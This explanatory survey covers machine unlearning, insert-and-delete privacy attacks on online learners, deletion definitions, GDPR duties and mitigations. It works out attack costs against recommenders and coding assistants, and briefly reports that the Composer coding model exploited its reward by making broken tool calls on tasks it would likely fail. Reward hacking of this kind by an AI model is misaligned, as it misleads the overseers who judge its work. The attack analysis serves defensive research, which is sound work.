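Guarantees for unlearning are usually weaker. Under them, the model after a deletion is close to one retrained without the deleted data, which protects the person who left from someone who sees only the later model. Several of the proofs also assume that people choose their deletions without looking at the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that some guarantees fail without this assumption. The assumption can be false even when nobody is attacking, because people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them.

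Their example uses sharded retraining with three shards. Every training example appears twice, and the operator puts each copy in a shard at random. Each sub-model only memorizes, returning the correct label for an example in its own shard and "don't know" for anything else. The three sub-models then vote. If an example's two copies are in different shards, which happens two times out of three, the correct label wins by two votes to one. If both copies are in the same shard, "don't know" wins.

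With 300 different examples, the system labels about 200 correctly. Its published answers reveal which examples have both copies in the same shard, and the adversary uses this to choose its deletions, removing both copies of each of the 200 labeled correctly. The system now fails on all of the remaining 100, because their copies share a shard. An operator who retrained from scratch would shuffle the records again and get about 67 of the 100 right. If the adversary had fixed its requests in advance, the remaining records would still have been spread at random, and the sharded model would have matched retraining perfectly.

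This adversary deletes two-thirds of the data, which no ordinary user could do. If it deleted only its own records, it would spoil the answers only for its own examples. The example therefore disproves the guarantee but is not a practical attack. Gupta and colleagues also tested neural networks on three image datasets, letting the adversary see every sub-model. The adversary guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose sub-model was most confident about it, then deleted the images it had assigned to half of the shards. The results again differed from those of retraining.

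Their repair applies differential privacy to the operator's random choices instead of the users' records. The system adds randomness to each vote, so that its answers reveal little about which shard holds what. Requests based on those answers are then almost as harmless as requests fixed in advance. Each answer still leaks a little, so the operator must reshuffle and retrain everything after a certain number of answers:

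$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon'^2 \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ applies to one answer, while $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ apply to all answers together. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\varepsilon' = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the limit is about 2,260 answers. A service with 400 million requests a day would reach it in half a second.

The guarantee is also weak, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it won't give useful parameters in most realistic settings. Under the guarantee, an outcome can be up to $e^{\alpha}$ times as likely as under retraining, plus an allowance $\beta$. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, $e^{\alpha}$ is about $1/\beta^2$, so if $\beta$ is 1 percent, the factor is about 10,000. In their experiments, however, much less noise than the proof requires stopped the attack, with a modest loss of accuracy.

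Some methods never had this weakness because the operator draws the noise only after a deletion request arrives, so the adversary can't have learned anything about it beforehand. But neither these methods nor the repair protects the people whose data remains, because perfect retraining meets the same standard and can still expose them.

### What other people's departures reveal

Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, argue that perfect retraining can also fail to protect the person who leaves. Suppose three people hold the numbers −2, 2, and either −1 or 1, and a system publishes the exact sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves; otherwise, everyone with a positive number leaves.

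| Third person's number | First sum | Numbers deleted | Sum afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

Someone who knows this rule and sees only the final sum can work out the third person's number. The operator removed that number correctly, but the number had already determined who else would leave.

Chourasia and Shah identify another leak in systems that store partial calculations to speed up later deletions, because those calculations may still contain traces of deleted records. Each new model can reveal so little about a deleted record that it passes the usual test, even though a long series of models reveals the whole record.

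Their own definition forbids hidden state of this kind. It also requires each model after a deletion to be close to one that could be produced without the deleted record. They prove that no system can meet this standard against adaptive requests unless it also protects the records that remain, since otherwise other people's requests can carry the deleted information forward. Differential privacy provides that protection. Suppose a method has a deletion loss of $\varepsilon_{dd}$ when requests are fixed, and each model is private with $\varepsilon_{dp}$. Against an adversary who reads $p$ models before choosing, the deletion loss is at most

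$$\varepsilon_{dd} + p\,\varepsilon_{dp}.$$

With $\varepsilon_{dd} = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_{dp} = 0.05$ and 20 models, the total is 1.1. (These values use Rényi divergence, a slightly different measure from the $\varepsilon$ defined earlier.)

Their algorithm adds noise at every training step. After a deletion, it continues training from the current model on the remaining data, again with noise. The noise protects the current records and gradually removes traces of the deleted ones. For convex problems, this takes about $4\kappa\ln(\varepsilon_{dp}/\varepsilon_{dd})$ steps, where $\kappa$ is larger for problems on which gradient descent is slow. If $\kappa$ is 10 and the operator wants $\varepsilon_{dd}$ to be a hundredth of $\varepsilon_{dp}$, each request takes about 185 passes over the data.

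This protects both groups, but the deletion guarantee assumes an adversary who sees only what the operator publishes after the deletion. Chourasia and Shah exclude attacks that compare outputs from before and after the deletion, and insert-and-delete attacks rely on that comparison.

Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper on protecting the undeleted shows how much such a comparison can reveal even if every output is harmless by itself. A system first publishes a random string of bits, $z$. When Alice deletes her record $x$, the system flips each bit of $z$ wherever $x$ has a 1, and publishes the result. If $z$ is 0110 and $x$ is 1011, the second output is 1101. Each string is completely random on its own, but comparing them reveals $x$ because they differ exactly where $x$ has a 1. Instead of Alice's record, the system could use that of someone who stayed. The system is contrived, but it passes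 a test that examines one output at a time, at least when the requests are fixed in advance.

New methods still leave this attacker out. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) addresses the extra training or lost accuracy that builds up over a long series of deletions. Operators usually compare the current model with one retrained without anyone who has ever left, and the gap between the two widens with every departure. The paper instead compares the current model with one from a run in which the latest group to leave had never joined but all earlier deletions still happened. For smooth, strongly convex problems, the operator can then use a fixed number of training steps per request without steadily losing accuracy.

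The proof protects each group that leaves, provided that requests don't depend on the published models and that the operator withdraws each model when it releases the next. An insert-and-delete attacker reads the model before choosing a request, and withdrawing the model doesn't erase the answers the attacker has saved. The operator must also treat requests that trigger one another as a single group, which is hard to do if one attacker uses many accounts.

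### Comparing the operator with one that never met Alice

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) uses ideas from cryptography to define deletion for any system that collects data, even one that trains no model. Its definition, now often called deletion-as-compliance, is the strict standard described earlier, which rules out bulletin boards and exact totals. It covers both the operator's internal state and what other people have seen. Because Alice's departure can't visibly change anything, the standard protects both her and those who stay from people who compare outputs.

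Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and privacy are separate goals. Their weaker standard lets the operator keep information about a user if other people have already seen it. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this allows too much. Under their standard, a bulletin board that records which posts people have read could keep all of those posts even after the users who wrote them had deleted them.

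Their alternative is deletion-as-control, the standard described earlier that perfect retraining meets. It lets the operator use Alice's data freely until she deletes it. After that, the operator's random choices must plausibly explain its internal state without reference to her.

For example, suppose an operator starts with the secret random string 0110. It flips bits according to each message it receives, as in the earlier example, but publishes nothing. Alice sends 1011, and the string becomes 1101. When she asks for deletion, the operator can leave the string alone, because the operator was just as likely to have started with 1101 and never received her message.

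The same reasoning applies to differentially private models. If Alice's data barely affected the published models or the operator's internal state, the operator can erase her stored record and leave the model as it is. The model's accuracy doesn't fall as more people leave, although the privacy noise limits it from the start. Benarroch and colleagues object that doing nothing to the model may be unacceptable if the point of deletion is to respect people's choices.

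A private model also protects the people who stay, but deletion-as-control doesn't require one.

### Protecting the people who stay

To close this gap, Cohen and colleagues follow their 2026 proof with a definition that protects only the people who stay. An algorithm is "undeleted-safe" if someone who knows its first output and the deleted values could reproduce everything it publishes later. Let $A(D)$ be the first output and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ the deleted records. There must be a procedure $\mathrm{Sim}$, called a simulator, for which

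$$\mathrm{Sim}(A(D), y_1, \dots, y_k) \approx \big(A(D),\ A(D, y_1),\ \dots,\ A(D, y_1, \dots, y_k)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the full series of outputs, and $\approx$ means the two sides have nearly the same distribution. An attacker who could have produced the later outputs on its own learns nothing new from them about anyone else. In the basic version, the attacker chooses its deletions in advance. Stronger versions let it choose each deletion after seeing the latest output, use outside knowledge about other people, and take control of more records during the attack.

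An exact total is undeleted-safe, since each new total is the old one minus the deleted number. The exact median is not undeleted-safe, as the example with 23 numbers shows. The first output was 1 whether the secret value was 1/4 or 3/4, so no simulator could have predicted the median after the deletion.

A noisy total both satisfies the definition and keeps the first output private. Suppose many people hold numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 50.3. The operator draws random noise of 2.1 and publishes 52.4. When someone deletes 0.7, the operator publishes 51.7, and when someone else deletes 0.4, the operator publishes 51.3. The operator never recalculates the total or draws new noise.

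Anybody can subtract these outputs and recover the 0.7, as with the reused noise in the earlier example. The definition deliberately allows this risk for people who leave, while the original noise still hides everyone else. In return, the error stays at 2.1 however many people leave. Protecting both groups with the tree method requires an error that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of deletions.

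Cohen and colleagues generalize this into a method with three steps. The operator finds totals from which it can calculate its answer, estimates them once with differential privacy, and then subtracts each deleted record's contribution. For the word "prize", the spam filter described earlier needs only two totals, the number of spam messages (1,000) and the number of those that contain the word (300). With noise these might become 1,003 and 296. If someone then deletes a spam message containing the word, they become 1,002 and 295. The method works only if the number of totals is small, because each one needs noise.

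Linear regression also fits, because its weights depend only on the totals $H$ and $b$. If the operator added noise to both at the start, an attacker who probed the model with its own records would recover only the noisy totals. But Quan and Montana's attack on a stranger who leaves would still work, because the attacker could recover the noisy totals before and after the stranger's deletion and subtract them, canceling the noise.

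An operator can meet the definition without honoring deletions. For example, an operator that publishes a median and ignores every later deletion request is undeleted-safe, because it reveals nothing more. A useful promise to users would therefore have to combine this definition with a standard for removing deleted data. The table shows which systems can meet each standard, assuming that the operator erases stored records on request.

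| System | Deletion-as-compliance | Deletion-as-control | Undeleted-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bulletin board | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exact total | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exact median, recomputed after each deletion | No | Yes | No |
| Private model, published once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For online learning, the main gap is that the definition starts from a fixed dataset and covers only deletions. Suppose a newcomer with the number 0.6 joins after the last deletion, and the operator simply adds it. The published total rises from 51.3 to 51.9, and anyone can subtract to find the newcomer's number. The definition is meant to protect people like the newcomer, who hasn't asked to leave. An operator could perhaps use the tree method for arrivals and exact subtraction for departures, so the error would grow only with arrivals. Cohen and colleagues don't give a definition or a proof for that case.

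### Unlearning while new records arrive

*Online Learning and Unlearning* covers streams in which new records arrive. Hu and colleagues require every output after a deletion to be close to what the learner would have produced if the stream were replayed with a blank in place of the deleted record. This protects the person whose record was deleted, but only in later outputs, and the proof assumes that the adversary fixed the whole stream in advance.

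Their simpler method, described earlier, adds noise only when someone's record is deleted. Between deletions it publishes each new model without noise, so comparing successive linear models can still expose the features of the newest person added. Another method first moves the model toward a solution calculated without the deleted record, which takes more computation but can reduce the noise.

Hu and colleagues measure the cost by regret, which is the learner's total loss over the stream minus the loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. For strongly convex problems with $T$ steps, $k$ deletions and $d$ parameters, the regret is at most of the order

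$$\log T + k^2 d.$$

Ten times as many deletions can therefore cause a hundred times as much loss. If real systems behave like this upper bound, an attacker could degrade a model just by repeatedly inserting and deleting records. A fully private online learner would protect everyone, but in the bounds that Hu and colleagues cite, the extra loss from a longer stream is also multiplied by the number of parameters.

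In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) aim for an exact match with retraining. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions, such as which recommendations users accept. Their learner stores its statistics as noisy totals in a tree, so that replacing one user changes the probability of any result by at most $\rho$. After a deletion, the operator can usually keep most of the earlier work and only occasionally has to retrain. The expected computation is about $\rho\sqrt{\ln T}$ times that of full retraining, or roughly 4 percent with $\rho = 0.01$ and $T$ equal to a million users. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the computation for deletion but requires more noise, so the system makes worse recommendations while it learns. The method suits problems with few possible situations and actions, and it assumes that the timing of deletions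 doesn't depend on the learner.

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study a model that learns one task after another and must later unlearn some of them. Training that preserves old skills also preserves what the model learned from deleted data, which conflicts with unlearning. The operator can hide what remains with noise, which needs almost no extra storage but harms accuracy, especially when the deleted task is recent. The operator can also store information about the curvature of the loss to correct the model more precisely. In both cases the operator publishes a noisy copy and continues training from a clean internal version. The guarantee covers each published copy separately, so it doesn't rule out the slow leak from hidden state that Chourasia and Shah describe.

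### Hiding whether someone took part

Replacing a deleted record with a blank keeps every other record in the same position in the stream. If the person had never joined, there might have been no blank, and every later record would have been one position earlier. The usual guarantee for streams compares two streams that differ in a single entry, so it hides what a person contributed but not necessarily whether they joined.

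Andersson and colleagues study this problem using the example of the testing center. Suppose the results without Alice would be 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. If Alice arrives first and tests positive, everyone else moves back a place and the last person is not tested. The results become 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Adding one person has changed all six entries, but the ordinary guarantee covers a change to only one.

Any counter whose noise doesn't depend on the data, including the tree method, provably needs an error of at least about $T^{1/3}$ over $T$ steps to hide such a shift. For a million steps that is around 100, ignoring $\varepsilon$ and logarithmic factors. A new counter avoids this limit, and its error grows only with powers of the logarithm of $T$. In a simulation of 10,000 steps, an attacker who knew the general pattern of results tried to tell whether someone had joined at the start. To keep the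 attacker's guesses to 55 percent correct, two existing counters needed three and nine times as much error as the new one.

Chan and colleagues solve the same problem for model training by randomizing the batch sizes. The operator holds incoming events and releases them in batches of between $U$ and $2U$. If the batch size were fixed, one extra event would push an event from each batch into the next for the rest of the stream. Random sizes let the operator hide this shift so that at most two neighboring batches differ. The tree method then adds up the batches' gradients.

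This protects everyone's participation in a single event, whether or not they later leave. The guarantee holds against an adversary who sees every model, knows when each one appeared, and influences the events that follow. The method adds delay as well as noise. $U$ is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and a constant of 1, each batch would contain between 28 and 56 events. A service with millions of users would fill such a batch almost immediately, but a model that learns from one small company's staff might take days.

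## Which online-learning systems are most at risk

A service with no formal guarantees can still be hard to attack, because the attack depends on how the service learns, deletes and answers in practice. The attacker has to see the effect of an inserted record, so a service is more at risk if new records change the live model quickly. Deletions also have to change the live model, preferably within hours, so that the attacker can remove the record and try again. A record is more likely to have a noticeable effect when only a few records determine an output, and the service has to show that output precisely enough to reveal a small change. Other users' records also change the model between readings and can hide the effect. Cheap accounts make the attack easier because an attacker with many accounts can submit many copies of a record.

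Fast learning, outputs that depend on few records, and cheap accounts may be enough for an attacker who only wants to change the model's behavior.

### How other users hide the attacker's record

Suppose adding the attacker's record raises a score by 1 if a certain stranger is in the data, and has no effect otherwise. Between the attacker's two readings, 10,000 other updates each raise or lower the score by 1 at random. Most of these cancel out, but together they typically still change the score by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing about whether the stranger is in the data from a single pair of readings.

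Averaging over $R$ repetitions divides the noise by $\sqrt{R}$. For the signal to be three times the noise, the attacker needs

$$1 = 3 \times \frac{100}{\sqrt{R}}, \qquad R = 90{,}000.$$

With only 100 other updates between readings, the noise is about 10 and the attacker needs 900 repetitions. Even then, an attacker who sets the cutoff halfway between 0 and 1 will be wrong about 7 percent of the time.

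Deleting the record should lower the score as much as inserting it raised it, so each insertion or deletion counts as one repetition. If the operator released a new model every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, 90,000 repetitions would take 51 years and 900 would take about six months.

Alternating insertions and deletions also cancels any steady trend in the score. If the score is already rising by 20 per release, it rises by 21 on average after an insertion and 19 after a deletion. Half the difference, 1, is the attacker's effect. An attacker who can only insert has to measure the trend separately, while doing nothing, and so needs four times as many readings for the same accuracy, 3,600 instead of 900.

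More accounts help even more. If $n$ other updates arrive between readings and the attacker submits $m$ copies of its record at once, it needs

$$R = \frac{9n}{m^2}$$

repetitions. With 10,000 other updates, 30 accounts reduce the number from 90,000 to 100, and 300 accounts reduce it to one. This assumes that the copies' effects add up, which is more likely when the attacker wants to push a score up or down than when it is looking for one stranger. In the median example, extra copies would only have moved the published value past the stranger's record.

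The difficulty of the attack depends on how many updates affect the output the attacker is reading. A large recommender may process millions of updates between two readings, but if only four of them affect the score of an obscure book, the attacker needs 36 repetitions. A large service can therefore expose people with unusual tastes almost as easily as a small one. A neural network protects them somewhat better, because records about unrelated subjects also change the parameters it uses for that book.

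The calculation also assumes that other users act independently. If thousands of them react to the same news story, their updates push the score in one direction, and averaging over a few releases won't remove the effect.

### What the law requires after a deletion request

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists six grounds in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), including withdrawn consent and data that the organization no longer needs. The report also lists five exceptions, such as data needed for legal claims.

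Article 12 normally gives an operator one month to respond to a request, and the UK regulator's guidance, *Right to erasure*, gives the same limit. The operator can refuse a request or charge for it if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Guidance from Finland's data protection authority, also titled *Right to erasure*, gives repeated requests as the main example, but the operator has to show that they are excessive. An operator would probably have good grounds to refuse a person who asked for 450 deletions in a row. If 450 accounts each asked once, the operator would first have to show that they belonged to the same person.

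It is less clear how far the right extends to a trained model. France's regulator, CNIL, holds in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights over a model unless it is anonymous, but that an operator may weigh the cost of a change against the harm to the person.

In the guidance's first example, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that accurately describes public figures' roles. The operator may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a model built for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the operator must in principle offer a solution, even though the customer had not objected to being in the training data.

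CNIL considers retraining the most effective solution and allows operators to do it periodically, so one run can handle many requests. Operators can extend the one-month limit by two months for complex or numerous requests. If the next retraining falls after the extended deadline, they can filter the model's outputs in the meantime. So even a regulator that applies the right to trained models doesn't expect them to change within hours. The 900 repetitions in the example would include 450 deletions, which would take more than 37 years at one a month. Far more than 100 other updates would normally arrive each month.

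### What companies do

Companies mostly leave trained models unchanged and only exclude deleted data from future training. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, attaches three conditions to this policy: the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model isn't memorizing or leaking data. If any condition isn't met, replacing the model at a planned update becomes an option again.

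Anthropic also leaves finished models unchanged. According to its *How long do you store my data?* page, if users allow training, Anthropic may keep their data in its training systems for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify them. Cursor's *Privacy Policy* offers to delete personal data, with exceptions, but doesn't promise to change a trained model. Other companies, including those that run recommender systems, may have different policies.

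Under such a policy, the attacker can still insert records and watch what happens, but a deletion request doesn't reset the probe or give the attacker a second change to measure.

The attacker may instead be able to wait for its record's effect to fade. In the earlier example of the shrinking bound, the effect almost disappeared after 50 updates, which would take about ten days at one update every five hours. The bound doesn't cover large neural networks, so the attacker would have to test whether the effect had faded.

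Many services also give users a faster way to reverse a record, such as removing a "like", withdrawing a rating or marking a message as "not spam". If the service keeps counts, it may subtract the record exactly. If it trains on the reversal as a new record, the second update may roughly cancel the first. Either could happen within minutes, which would make these buttons more useful to an attacker than the legal right to erasure. Little is public about how particular companies process these reversals.

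Some organizations don't even delete the stored data properly. For the EDPB's report, 32 regulators collected answers from 764 organizations. Some closed a person's account but kept the data. Others tried to anonymize the data instead of deleting it, often with poor techniques, and many didn't delete it from their backups and gave no reason. If an operator removes only the name from a record and keeps training on the rest, the model won't change. But more than half of the organizations were public bodies, so the survey is weak evidence about online learners.

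### Filters that replace a change to the model

An output filter can satisfy some deletion requests without changing any parameters, so an attacker can't use the deletion to learn about the people whose data remains. But the filter can expose the people who asked for deletion. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about 99 doctors in a town and refuses to discuss the hundredth. Anyone who tries all the names can guess which doctor objected. CNIL warns that a blacklist of people may make membership inference easier for this reason, and recommends general rules against producing personal data.

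Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, propose a filter that collects deletion requests and processes them in periodic rounds. It groups the material by topic and has a language model write a refusal rule for each group. When a user asks a question, the system finds the closest rules and checks whether any applies. In tests on three hazardous subjects, it refused at least 93 percent of the questions it was meant to refuse. It also refused about 3 percent of the questions in a general knowledge test.

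That affects about one ordinary question in 30, a fairly high rate for honest users. A rule about a topic could also block answers about people who never asked for deletion. An attacker might exploit this by submitting material about a competitor's product and then asking for that material to be deleted. The paper doesn't test this attack, and an operator could prevent it by having someone read each rule before it takes effect.

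### Comparing deployed systems

The table applies the six conditions to common systems. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how such systems usually work, not on an operator's own account. All entries in the two risk columns are inferred.

| System | When new records change the model | Whether deletion changes the live model | Privacy risk to other users (inferred) | Risk of manipulation (inferred) |
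|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large recommender or ad ranker | Often 30 to 60 minutes (*CS3*) | Probably not (inferred) | Low, but higher for obscure items | High |
| Spam or fraud filter | Minutes to days (inferred) | Perhaps, if users can reverse a report (inferred) | Low | High |
| Search suggestions | Hours to days (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Low | Moderate |
| Phone keyboard's shared model | Days to weeks (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Low | Low |
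| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours (Jain) | Not promised (Cursor) | Low | Low to moderate |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours (Jackson and colleagues) | Not promised (Cursor) | Low | Low to moderate |
| Coding model for one company | Hours to days (inferred) | Depends on the operator (inferred) | Moderate, or high if deletion works quickly | High |
| Chatbot retrained periodically | Months (inferred) | No, only future models (Anthropic) | Low | Low |
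| Assistant's memory of one user | At once (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Very low | Very low |
| Assistant's memory shared by a team | At once (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | High | High |

The most exposed system would be a small shared model that recalculates after every deletion and returns exact numbers. For example, a company might use a linear model to predict bills for 50 clinics, updating the model whenever a clinic adds or withdraws a record. An attacker with one clinic's account could use the linear-model attack to recover other clinics' data. A system like this attracts less attention than a commercial chatbot, and its operator may consider it safe because it is simple.

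A recommender learns quickly and often has separate parameters for each item, so a few records can decide how an obscure item ranks. Users usually see a ranked list without scores, but an attacker can still notice when two items swap places. The main privacy risk is therefore to people with unusual tastes, as in the 2011 recommender attack, which didn't need deletion. Deleting something from a viewing history may change the user's own recommendations at once even if the shared model hasn't forgotten the record, because the history is an input to the model as well as training data.

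Spam filters show only a coarse result, but spammers can send test messages to their own accounts and see which ones reach the inbox. They have a strong reason to change the filter and little interest in other people's data. Search suggestions are also coarse. Operators can protect rare searches by suggesting a phrase only after many people have typed it, although an attacker with enough accounts could pose as all but one of those people.

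When phone keyboards use federated learning, the server sends each new model to the phones, so an attacker who controls one phone can read the shared parameters exactly. But if each new model combines changes from thousands of phones, one person's contribution is hard to isolate.

An assistant with stored memory reacts to insertions and deletions at once, although it isn't strictly an online learner, because the operator adds notes to the model's input without changing its parameters. An attacker can probe only their own notes if each user's are kept separate, but if a team shares them, the attacker may be able to add and remove notes and see how the assistant's use of other people's notes changes.

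### Coding assistants

Tab has a short cycle, but its scale makes any one user's effect hard to detect. At 400 million requests a day, about 33 million arrive in two hours. If each moved a score by 1 at random, the attacker would need about 300 million repetitions. This estimate overstates the noise, because many requests don't affect the same output or contribute to training. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on data from users who turn on Privacy Mode. The attacker would have to turn it off, and could not learn anything through training about people who keep it on.

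Tab also shows only suggestions, not probabilities. Jain explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion when it estimates that $p$ is at least 25 percent.

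A threshold hides small changes unless the attacker can push the value to the threshold. Suppose a model learns the fraction of times programmers accept a suggestion, and the system shows the suggestion only if that fraction is at least 25 percent. Programmers have accepted a suggestion for an obscure software library 30 times out of 100. If the attacker rejects it 20 times, the acceptance rate falls to 25 percent and the suggestion still appears. After one more rejection, the rate is 24.8 percent and the suggestion disappears. The old attack on rounded counts works the same way, except that the attacker adds dummy records instead of false rejections.

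The attacker can't work out the full totals, because ten acceptances out of 20 would also have taken 21 rejections to cross the threshold. But the attacker has still removed a useful suggestion for everyone else. Tab's real reward is more complicated, and the network also learns from similar code, so 21 rejections would probably have much less effect. The example shows why rare situations are easier to manipulate than common ones.

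Composer's engineers test each new version and, according to Jackson and colleagues, deploy it only if the results are good. These tests should catch broad damage but could easily miss a change that affects one obscure library.

Their account also shows how leaving records out can distort training. The engineers at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples earned no negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Deletion requests could create a similar bias if people mostly deleted sessions that had gone badly and the operator later retrained on what was left.

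A model for one organization would be easier to attack because it would have fewer users to mask the effect of each one's data. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organizations. They also say training on live interactions is noisy and needs large batches, so a version with few users might have to update less often.

Smaller teams can also build such a system themselves. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source setup for training a code-completion model on live feedback. The setup records an acceptance when the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if the programmer makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The attacker would usually be a colleague, or someone using a colleague's account. If everyone on the team can already read all the code, an attack can expose little. The risk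 is greater if contractors or separate client teams share the model but can't see each other's work.

### Batching and delays

An operator can slow the attack by releasing new models less often. Suppose 100 other updates arrive each hour. With hourly releases, the attacker needs 900 repetitions, which take about five weeks. If the operator releases a model every ten hours, 1,000 other updates arrive between releases. The attacker then needs 9,000 repetitions of ten hours each, which take about ten years.

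This works only if the attacker can't submit more records in the longer interval. An attacker who submits one record an hour has ten in each batch and, if their effects add up, needs only 90 repetitions, which take the same 900 hours as before. The operator therefore has to limit how much each person can contribute to a release, not just how much they can submit per hour.

Less frequent releases have drawbacks for everyone. Recommendations take longer to reflect news and changes in taste. For coding assistants, delay also makes training harder, because the method works best on data from the current version. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions increases the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

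The operator can also hold new records for a few days before training on them. Any record the attacker deletes during that time never reaches the model. Fu and colleagues note that the attacker can't observe the effect of insertions and deletions that both happen between two model versions it queries. The attacker can wait longer before requesting deletion, so a holding period slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

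A holding period can help honest users too. CNIL's *Informing data subjects* encourages organizations with particularly sensitive data to tell people that their data is in a training set, then wait before training on it. This gives people time to object while their data is still easy to remove.

Delaying deletions is harder to justify. If the operator processes them once a month, the attacker can observe the effect of a deletion at most 12 times a year, and other people's deletions in the same batch help hide the effect of its own. But a person whose private information appears in the model's answers may have to wait weeks for a correction. In urgent cases, the operator could filter the information out of the model's answers until the deletion is processed, though an attacker might then claim that its request was urgent.

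### Coarser outputs and limits on accounts

Rounding the score helps most on systems with almost no other activity. There, the rounded score would usually not move at all, and the attacker would first have to push it to a rounding boundary with dummy records. Rounding helps less in the example with 100 other updates, where the score already varies by about 10 between readings. If the operator rounds it to the nearest 10, the number of repetitions rises only from 900 to about 1,050, because other users' random changes sometimes carry the score across a boundary and the average over many readings still reveals the attacker's small effect.

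Most people lose little if a service rounds or hides its scores, but researchers, auditors and business customers may need exact ones. An operator could give exact scores only to verified customers, which would protect the model from casual attackers but not from a dishonest customer.

Limits on accounts are more effective because the number of repetitions an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the square of the number of copies. In the example with 10,000 other updates, an attacker with 300 accounts needs one repetition, one with 30 needs 100, and one with three needs 10,000. An operator can ask for a payment or a verified phone number, or give new accounts little influence until they have been active for some time.

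Each of these measures makes the service worse for some honest users. A fee excludes those who can't pay, and identity checks require users to hand over more personal data to protect their privacy. If new accounts count for less, the model learns slowly about new users, who may be the people it serves worst.

An operator could also refuse to train on a record that the same user has already submitted and deleted. This would stop the simplest loop with little effect on other users. But the operator would have to keep a fingerprint of the deleted record, and that fingerprint may itself be personal data. An attacker could also evade the check by making small changes to each new copy.

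### Whether anyone has carried out the attack

It is unclear whether anyone has used an insert-and-delete attack against a live service outside research. The EDPB's report lists seven recurring problems with erasure, and none involves an attacker. But the regulators asked how organizations handled requests and did not look for misuse, so this is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Jackson and colleagues describe ways Composer exploited its reward, but no manipulation by users.

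Most organizations in the EDPB survey had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70 percent received fewer than ten a year. A long series of requests would stand out at these organizations, but it would be less obvious on a consumer service where users delete records by pressing a button.

The EDPB praises organizations whose software automatically records each deletion as proof. The same logs could help detect an attack if they recorded when each account submitted and deleted its records, without keeping the contents. But hundreds of accounts that each inserted and deleted one record would look much like ordinary customers, unless the operator also noticed that they had asked the same questions before and after doing so.
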